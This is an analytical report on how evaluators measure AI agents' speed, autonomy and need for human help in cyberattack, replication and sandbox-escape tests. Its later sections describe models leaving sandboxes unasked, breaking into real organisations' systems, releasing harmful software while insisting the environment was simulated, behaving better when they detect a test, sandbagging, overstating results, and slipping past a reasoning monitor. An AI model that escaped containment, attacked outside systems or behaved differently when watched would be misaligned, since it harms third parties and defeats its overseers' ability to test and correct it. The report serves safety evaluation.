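The same number of hours did not represent the same amount of work, because ARTEMIS ran up to eight agents at once, and 2.8 on average. For the professionals, the researchers measured active time, counting periods in which a person typed at least once every three minutes. Active time did not correlate with success, partly because some people started a long automated scan and came back later for the results. Ranking the agents by finishing time would have put OpenAI's Codex near the top, since it reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, but it outscored only two of the professionals.

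The study is best known for ARTEMIS coming second overall and costing $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but these results come from different versions. The version that came second used a mixture of models, had nine valid findings and cost $59 an hour. The $18 version used only GPT-5, had six valid findings and came seventh, but beat half of the professionals.

The cost of human work is also debatable. Sixty dollars an hour corresponds to the average US salary for this work, about $125,000 a year, but Lin and colleagues paid each participant $2,000, or up to $200 an hour. The agents' figures cover only fees for using the models. They leave out pay for the researcher who watched the agents throughout and the member of the university's IT staff who monitored the network.

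By 2026 agents were doing better in both kinds of comparison. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), autonomous agents attempted the same new challenges as human teams and came second overall. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on challenges that the research organisation RAND had earlier given to people. Those participants had eight hours and help from 2025 chatbots, and almost none solved the harder challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, working as agents, solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for all the challenges totalled less than $20.

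A person had to step in when a program froze, so the agents' times depended partly on how quickly someone noticed. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target system, so its time understates how long it would have taken to attack from scratch.

### Comparing a model's time with a defender's

Only elapsed time can be compared directly with a defender's response time. An evaluator can estimate it from tokens if they know how quickly a particular model uses them on a particular service. At the rate GPT-6.2 Astra reached on Zero Energy, the 2.5 million tokens allowed in the first container-escape tests would last about half an hour, and at the rate of the software benchmark, over an hour. A team that takes 45 minutes to respond would be in time only in the second case. Dollar figures help to estimate how many copies of the model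 an attacker can afford to run, but not how long any of them will take.

To apply time-based security, an operator also needs to know the defenders' detection and response times. A team that noticed an attack on Zero Energy after three hours and needed two more to stop it would have stopped even the fastest run 18 minutes before it finished. If the team had noticed after six hours, it would still have stopped a run of median length, but not the fastest one. An operator therefore needs to know the spread of run times as well as the median, especially when an attacker can run many copies.

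None of these tests included a team trying to stop the agents. The test by Lin and colleagues came closest. The university's security staff saw suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, but they knew about the test and approved the actions by hand. In April AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents, but Zero Energy has only the automated part of this.

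Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but warn that these are much more complex and expensive to build. The results would depend on the defenders' skill. If a well-staffed team stopped a model after two hours, a company with one administrator on call could not assume it would do the same.

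## How is human help counted?

Evaluators have no common unit for human help. Some compare an agent's results with and without hints, and others classify the user's role. Studies of real use count interruptions or estimate how much of the work people did. These methods can give very different figures for the same operation. Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10–20% of the effort in a spying campaign it uncovered in 2025, but its examples suggest that people accounted for only about 3–5% of the working time.

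### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without involving its user, who may be a person or another AI agent. Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
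| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and helps when the agent is stuck, for example with a password |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

Engineers have used similar scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this one to sort agents by risk, and traces the idea to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

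The same level number can mean different things on different autonomy scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. On one, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when people call on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3. AISI has assigned one of five autonomy levels to each of over 1,000 pieces of software that connect agents to financial tools, based on what the software allows an agent to do. Feng and colleagues would call that agency, which they separate from autonomy. In their terms, an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency.

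A level on Feng and colleagues' scale describes how developers set up an agent, not how much help it needs, since developers can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. To measure the need for help, the researchers propose an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator first runs the agent alone. If it misses a chosen pass mark, a person on standby approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and becomes more involved each time until the agent passes. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to pass.

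This would be expensive, because an agent that needs the most help has to attempt the tasks five times. The result would also depend on who is on standby. A security expert's advice might get an agent through a task that it would fail with advice from a novice.

An agent that needs less help isn't always more dangerous. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds once its user approves a single action may be about as risky as one that needs no approval. This applies more when the user is an attacker than when the user is a company's engineer, who might refuse.

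### Guided and unguided runs

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), an early cyber benchmark, measured the effect of help directly. It took 40 tasks from four hacking competitions and, unlike METR, used the time of the fastest competing human team as the human time for each task. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

The researchers ran eight models with and without guidance. In unguided runs, the agent received only the task. In guided runs, it received a series of questions, or subtasks, that led it through the solution, such as which file contained a weakness. The final question was the same as the original task, so the researchers could compare how often the agent solved it in each kind of run. The table shows four of the models.

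| Model | Solved without guidance | Solved with guidance | Average share of subtasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 20.5% |

Guidance raised the scores of four of the eight models, made no difference to one and lowered the scores of three. Each of those three solved one task fewer, which may be chance, since the models had only one attempt at each task. The step limits also differed, with 15 steps for an unguided task and five for each subtask of a guided one. On a guided task with five subtasks, an agent had 25 steps in total, but only five for the final question. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the hints and the step limits.

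Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, but GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes once it was given guidance.

Cybench scores have since reached the maximum. NIST, the US standards agency, reports 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Claude Opus 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the tasks it was given in each of ten attempts, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about leading models. Guidance cannot improve a perfect score, so Cybench can no longer measure how much help such a model needs. Measuring that would require harder tasks, and the answer might still vary by model, as it did in the container-escape tests, where hints helped Opus 4.5 much more than GPT-5.

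### Passing the parts and doing the whole

On Cybench, o1-preview answered nearly half of the subtasks but solved only a tenth of the tasks. The same gap between completing parts of a task and completing all of it affects tests of autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called this group of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*.

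AISI's 2025 *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. It tests them with 20 evaluations in sandboxes, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

The best model in the first results had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time meets it if attempts are independent.

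AISI later reported success rates on 11 of the evaluations. The best model from early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models scored above 60%. Models have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably score higher. A later benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), has five tasks and scores replication and persistence on levels from 0 to 5.

AISI concludes from RepliBench that a model unable to do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that can do them all might still fail to replicate. Outside the test, it would have to carry out the steps in sequence without being detected. The evaluators also help in a way that a count of interventions would miss, by dividing the problem into parts and giving the agent a working starting point for each one. An agent on its own would have to make the plan and work from whatever its earlier steps produced.

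The same scores on each stage of a task can give very different chances of completing the whole task. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, and the outcomes are independent. If one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If it can try each stage up to five times without anyone noticing, its chance is about 99% per stage and 96% overall.

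AISI tests models on complete cyberattacks as well as on the individual steps. In December 2025, it reported that models still struggled with challenges that required success at several stages. By May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed every attack simulation AISI was then using, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Models that are equally good at the individual steps may still differ on complete attacks, as GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did in AISI's tests.

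### People's share of a spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed break-ins. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical work" and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It defines neither term, and it inferred the split from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude rather than from a list of tasks.

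The figure of four to six human decision points comes from a shorter post by Anthropic, which gives it as a rough number "per hacking campaign". The full account has no such count. It sometimes uses "campaign" to mean the attack on a single target. If the post does too, the whole operation could have involved many more than six decisions. If all 30 or so attacks had reached every decision point, the total would have been 120 to 180, though many probably ended earlier.

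Anthropic also gives working times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. If the operator's shortest time in each example is paired with Claude's shortest, and the longest with the longest, the operator accounts for 3–5% of the total time. The estimate of 10–20% may be higher because it includes choosing targets and starting the attacks, or because the examples are not typical. It is unclear whether any of these figures include the work of building the software that directed Claude.

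At several points, the operators had to approve the next stage of an attack. They also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A count of decision points does not separate these two kinds of help, although a script could replace a person who approves everything, while a person who catches false results supplies an ability that the agent lacks.

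Some security specialists were sceptical of the account, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because it relies on Anthropic's own usage records. A day after publishing the shorter post, Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second. At its peak, Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second. The 80–90% figure is therefore best read as a rough judgement that Claude did most of the technical work.

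### How long agents run between interventions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use of the company's models, including its programming agent, Claude Code. The study's main measure is turn duration, the elapsed time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic puts more emphasis on the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. This duration rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and has fallen somewhat since mid-January. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks, as well as better models, contributed to it.

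A longer turn does not always mean more autonomy, because turn length also depends on how fast the model writes. Anthropic offers a version of Opus 4.6 that writes 2.5 times as fast as the regular one, and it would have shorter turns while needing just as much help. Turn durations are also not comparable with time horizons, such as the nearly five hours METR estimated for Opus 4.5, because time horizons measure how long tasks take humans.

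The study also counts interventions, which comes closer to measuring help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, the sessions may have changed in length or content over those months.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than to help them. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Counting every interruption as help would understate the agents' capabilities.

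Approvals and interruptions can move in opposite directions. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Whether experienced users appear to supervise more or less therefore depends on which measure is counted. Anthropic attributes the pattern to experienced users no longer checking each action and instead watching for problems.

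Anthropic also examined about a million actions by its customers' agents. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them, but this is probably too high, since checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). These figures measure how much freedom people give their agents, not how the agents would have done without them.

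### What the scaffold contributes

None of these counts includes the work of building a scaffold, which can greatly affect the results. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best scaffold needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. These gains support AISI's view that its time-horizon test understates what models can do because it uses a simple scaffold.

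*ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 programming problems. The best one solved 147, but the five together solved 184. *ReCreate* attributes the other 37 to the limits of the best scaffold rather than of the model. Some of the 37 may be due to extra attempts, because five runs with one scaffold would probably also solve more problems than one run.

Elaborate scaffolds can contain their builders' knowledge. AISI's improvements included instructions about known attack patterns, so part of the ten-point gain may have come from what people wrote into the prompt. If so, crediting the whole gain to the model's autonomy would be wrong, even though nobody helped during the runs.

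The choice of scaffold can also change how models compare. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each Cybench task, and each model solved 17.5% of the tasks with the standard scaffold. With a scaffold that offered a fuller command line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20% and GPT-4o solved 10%. Using the same scaffold for every model may therefore still favor one model over another.

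More engineering of a model's scaffold does not always improve its results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's simple general-purpose scaffolds with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. METR randomly resampled its results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

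METR was not very surprised, because the companies designed these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. AISI, by contrast, built its scaffold specifically for cyber tasks. The two results are compatible if fitting the scaffold to the job helps and adding features does not.

It hardly matters for estimating danger whether the model or the scaffold's builders produced the result. Help during a run takes someone's time on every run, but people can keep reusing a scaffold. If a team spends 500 hours building one and runs it 1,000 times, the work comes to half an hour per run. Even that much work may be unnecessary, since an agent built in 17 hours matched the score of one built in 500 hours in Petrov and Volkov's first competition. A simple scaffold is better for comparing how independent two models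 are, because less of the result comes from the scaffold's builders.

Models can now do some of the scaffold-building themselves. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one agent attempts a set of tasks, a second agent reads the records of those attempts and rewrites the first one's scaffold, and the cycle repeats. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) proposes adding a third agent that scores and diagnoses each attempt. People still usually design the cycle and the rewriting agent's scaffold. According to *RRSI* (2026), the reported gains often disappear on a different set of tasks, which suggests that some of these scaffolds are fitted to the test tasks and don't improve the agent in general.

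Simple scaffolds are still informative when models can write their own tools. If a model starts with only a command line and writes the tools it needs during the attempt, human help contributed little to its success. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have used up its tokens before its tools were useful. If the model instead starts with a scaffold it wrote in earlier attempts, no person has helped it, but it has an advantage that a new agent would lack. Its escape time would therefore be weak evidence of how long a new agent would need.

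## Does a result in a test predict danger outside it?

A fast, unaided escape in a test shows that a model could probably escape a similar sandbox if it tried. It is weak evidence of whether the model would try without being asked. In most of the incidents developers and evaluators disclosed in 2026, the models had a working internet connection and no barrier to defeat, so their skill at escaping mattered less than what they did with the connection.

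### Leaving a sandbox unasked

Siren, the propensity test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani built at Anthropic, deliberately makes escape easy, so differences in skill should have little effect on the results. Faisal (2026) counts 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, which are the same for every model, in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary software job, and something that would help, such as a file or a password, lies just outside the sandbox. Nobody tells the agent to leave or gives it permission to. The weakened sandboxes run inside a stronger one, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

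Anthropic records three outcomes. The agent may reach outside the sandbox or try to, it may use what it finds there, and it may use it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use. Each outcome depends on the one before, so

P(misaligned use) = P(reaching outside) × P(use, given reaching outside) × P(no authorisation, given use).

Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards it adds to released products. Claude Mythos 5 went as far as misaligned use in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5) did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. Out of 1,700 scenarios, that is about 440 for Mythos 5 and between 10 and 27 for each of the newest models.

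The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Only about 2% to 8% of those exits ended in misaligned use, a figure calculated by dividing the range for misaligned use by the range for exits. An evaluator who counted every exit as equally bad would have missed most of the improvement.

Ability probably increased as misuse decreased between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. O’Rahilly and Kaviani expect more capable models to be better at finding ways out, so a test of escape skill would probably rate Mythos 5.2 as more dangerous than Mythos 5, while Siren rates it as much less dangerous.

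An experiment with the prompt separates ability from behaviour more cleanly. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox in the prompt and listed six rules about its boundaries, each model became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. The models and sandboxes were the same, so the models' ability to get out cannot have changed.

Other changes to the prompt suggest that models sometimes reached outside because they read their instructions as permitting it. According to Faisal, removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

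Anthropic does not know exactly why the newer models do better, though training on respecting boundaries may have helped. It also warns that the percentages are not probabilities for ordinary use. The scenarios are meant to be tempting, and nobody knows how often real work puts an agent in a similar position.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case of a pre-release model escaping a sandbox and posting to the code-sharing site GitHub.

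The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company had left a connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

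AISI also had an incident. It had deliberately given models internet access, and its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes.

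| Models | Barrier to the internet | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release OpenAI model | An isolated environment, which they broke out of | Compromised some of Hugging Face's systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | None, by mistake | Concluded that the target was a real company and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | None, by mistake | Released harmful software, which ran on 15 outside systems, while stating that the internet was simulated |
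| Internal Anthropic research model (one run) | None, by mistake | Broke into a company's system, then stopped on concluding that it was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | None, by mistake | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's test | None, on purpose | Took 19 unsanctioned actions |

### What a speed or autonomy score would have predicted

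The OpenAI incident is the best case for treating unaided escape as a warning sign. The models got past a real barrier without help, using a large amount of computation. A high score on hard escape tasks with a large token budget would therefore have been relevant evidence beforehand. A fast completion time would have added less, since the later activity lasted a whole weekend.

No escape score would have predicted much about Anthropic's four incidents, because the connection was already open. Anthropic describes the methods used in the first three as basic. Autonomy is more relevant, because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by a single copy of the model, with no person taking part. An agent that needed correcting every hour could not have done this.

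But an autonomy score would have shown only that all the models could work alone for that long, not which of them would stop. Anthropic considers the internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, yet the research model ended its attack when it concluded that the target was real, and Mythos 5 did not. Part of that difference was luck. The research model usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the same run.

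Ranking the models by strength would also have ranked them incorrectly by harm. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models it had identified by then, caused the most serious damage.

The Mythos 5 run shows that the escape can be a small part of an attack. The model took 1,881 actions, reaching the internet at about the 30th and releasing its harmful software at around the 1,400th. Measuring the time to escape would have covered less than 2% of the run's actions. There was plenty of time to step in during the roughly 1,370 actions between the escape and the release, but nobody was watching the logs during the run.

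Detection was so slow that the models' speed hardly mattered. Anthropic identified the April activity on 24 July and the January incident in August. Two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published. If the 34-hour run had taken two weeks, it would still have finished long before anyone looked. Speed did matter once the harmful software was public, because 15 systems ran it in the hour or so before the website hosting it automatically removed it.

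Rates from different sources also need different denominators. The chance of an incident is roughly

P(incident) = P(the situation arises) × P(the model acts, given the situation).

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs in AISI's test, or about one in five. That seems to leave one affected run among the 79 by other models. When Anthropic simulated a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The very low rate in the first review therefore probably reflects how rarely the situation arose, and is no reason to think the model would have behaved well in it.

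An escape time helps estimate the chance that a model succeeds if it acts, which was already high in most of these cases. It is not an estimate of either of the other two probabilities.

### Behavioural tests also missed it

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5's behaviour before release gave no more warning of the incidents than the measures of ability did. Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as roughly level with Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of every other earlier Claude model. It had noted that the model sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, but had noted nothing as severe as the incidents. It had never tested a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits.

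In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model to be misaligned. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that this model was more prone to escaping sandboxes than production models, but could still look largely normal on broad safety tests.

Results from narrower tests agree more closely. In the simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5. In Siren, the rates of misaligned use were 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Both tests rank the models in the same order, and in each, Mythos 5's rate is two to three times that of Mythos 5.1, but the percentages differ widely between tests. These tests may therefore be better at ranking models than at predicting a rate. However, Anthropic built the simulation after the incidents, and it is easier to design a test that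 reproduces a known failure than one that reveals a failure before it happens.

### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can distort both kinds of test, since a model might behave better than usual in a test of propensity or perform worse than it can in a test of ability. According to IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness*, some models already reason about how to respond strategically. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports similar findings for Chinese models, including a score of 60% for Kimi K2.6 on one measure of evaluation awareness.

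O'Rahilly and Kaviani also examine the problem in Siren. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a short commentary on the results, reports Anthropic's warning that the newer models may be more cautious because they suspect a test. The concern is reasonable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic did not report how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

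A simple calculation shows when this would matter for Siren. Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share s of scenarios. Then

m = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₂,

where m is the measured rate of misuse, m₁ is the rate when the model recognises the test and m₂ is the rate when it does not. Take a measured rate of 1%, and assume that the model never misuses anything in a test it recognises. If s is 43%, the rate in unrecognised scenarios is about 1.8%, which is still tiny beside the 25.8% for Mythos 5. If s is 95%, the rate is 20%, and nearly all of the improvement could be an illusion. The 43% comes from a different set of scenarios, so the share in Siren could be higher or lower.

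Another experiment gives a second check on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If the newest models recognised every Siren scenario as a test and the effect were equally strong, their true rates of misuse would be about five times the measured ones, or 3% to 8%, which would still be an improvement on Mythos 5.1. This is a rough guide at best, because peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and describes the results as very tentative.

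Recognising a test can also make models behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

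Mythos 5's conduct on the open internet fits this finding. It kept stating that it was in a simulation where its assignment was to attack things. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Anthropic later withdrew that judgement. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the evidence to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions.

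The model's statements about its surroundings also had little influence on its actions. At one decision point, Anthropic edited the record to make it more obvious that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in around 45% of reruns, about as often as before. It stopped taking that route only when told unmistakably that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect on its behavior.

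Evaluators have tried to make tests harder to recognise. When AISI ran real deployment tasks through a new testing tool, models could not reliably tell the tool's versions from the originals, but scenarios written to test safety were still somewhat recognisable. OpenAI replays records of real use to a new model before release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* looks at types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half. The replays predicted the new frequency better than the previous model's record did in 8 of 11 comparisons, and better than a set of difficult prompts did in 4 of 4. The method works for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample, but a situation that comes up once in 23,500 runs would be easy to miss.

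### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, might affect speed and autonomy scores more than pass rates. A model could take a slow route or ask for help it didn't need and still pass the test. Its speed and autonomy scores would then make it look less dangerous than it is.

Hidden behaviour of this sort is hard to rule out. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, published by the research group FAR.AI in 2025, summarises work by Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which models became more likely to do harm covertly when researchers removed their awareness of being tested. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results and that other low-severity misbehaviour might have gone undetected. An early version of the same model had already caused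 the January incident, which nobody had yet noticed. That incident was not sandbagging, but it shows how much an assessment can miss.

### Errors in both directions

Containment tests may exaggerate the danger, because evaluators plant the weaknesses in most of them and a well-kept sandbox might have none of these. But set-up mistakes are common, which weakens this argument. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal tests in which models had used various mistakes in how staff configured their sandboxes. None of these compromised outside systems, and in tests that used its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. OpenAI's models, however, got out through a weakness that nobody had planted.

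Like AISI's cyber ranges, the tests also have no defenders. Real attackers would often face some. But the absence of defenders was close to realistic for the organisations that Claude broke into, since those that Anthropic had contacted had not noticed the break-ins.

Testing with the safeguards off more clearly overstates the danger, at least for released models. Anthropic found that the filters it runs on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the check on agents' actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of them. But one newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

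Token limits, by contrast, lower test scores. The 2.5 million tokens allowed in the first container-escape tests would last an agent roughly an hour, while even the shortest run in Anthropic's incidents took about ten hours. The Mythos 5 run would probably have reached the internet within that limit, but it would have stopped long before it did any harm. Simple scaffolds also lower scores, as do refusals like GPT-5.2's.

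Which errors matter more depends on where the model will run. For a released product with filters and monitoring, a score from an undefended test with the safeguards off probably overstates the danger from the model's own actions. But in a laboratory testing a new model, the safeguards are often off, the budgets are large, and until the summer of 2026 commonly nobody was watching. All of the incidents in the table happened under these conditions, which are the ones that supposedly make tests too pessimistic.

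## How do these measurements affect decisions about release?

Developers rarely decide whether to release a model based on a single score. Most publish a framework that describes dangerous abilities in words and sets out the safeguards they require. Developers use test results as evidence of whether a model fits these descriptions. Several of the descriptions depend on how much a model can do without human help, and a few include a cost or a rate of progress. None of those discussed here depends on how long an escape takes.

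### Ruling an ability out

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Developers often ask whether they can rule out an ability, which is a stricter standard than not having seen it. As in the container-escape tests, a few failed attempts rule out little. To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the model would have to fail about 300 times in a row. A developer that can't run that many attempts has to rely on expert judgement or assume that the model has the ability.

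### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Both require the model to work without human help, but neither limits the time or tokens it may use. OpenAI also does not define how many systems count as "many".

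A model could therefore qualify even if it needs three weeks of computation, but might not if it needs ten minutes of an engineer's advice. This is odd if the user is an attacker who is willing to give that advice.

OpenAI does set a time for a different ability, AI self-improvement. One way for a model to reach the Critical level is to bring about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

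OpenAI's 2025 framework has no threshold for escaping containment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI put autonomous replication, sandbagging and bypassing safety mechanisms among its "research categories", for which it was still developing tests. A high score on a container-escape test could support a finding about cyber ability, but would not by itself trigger safeguards.

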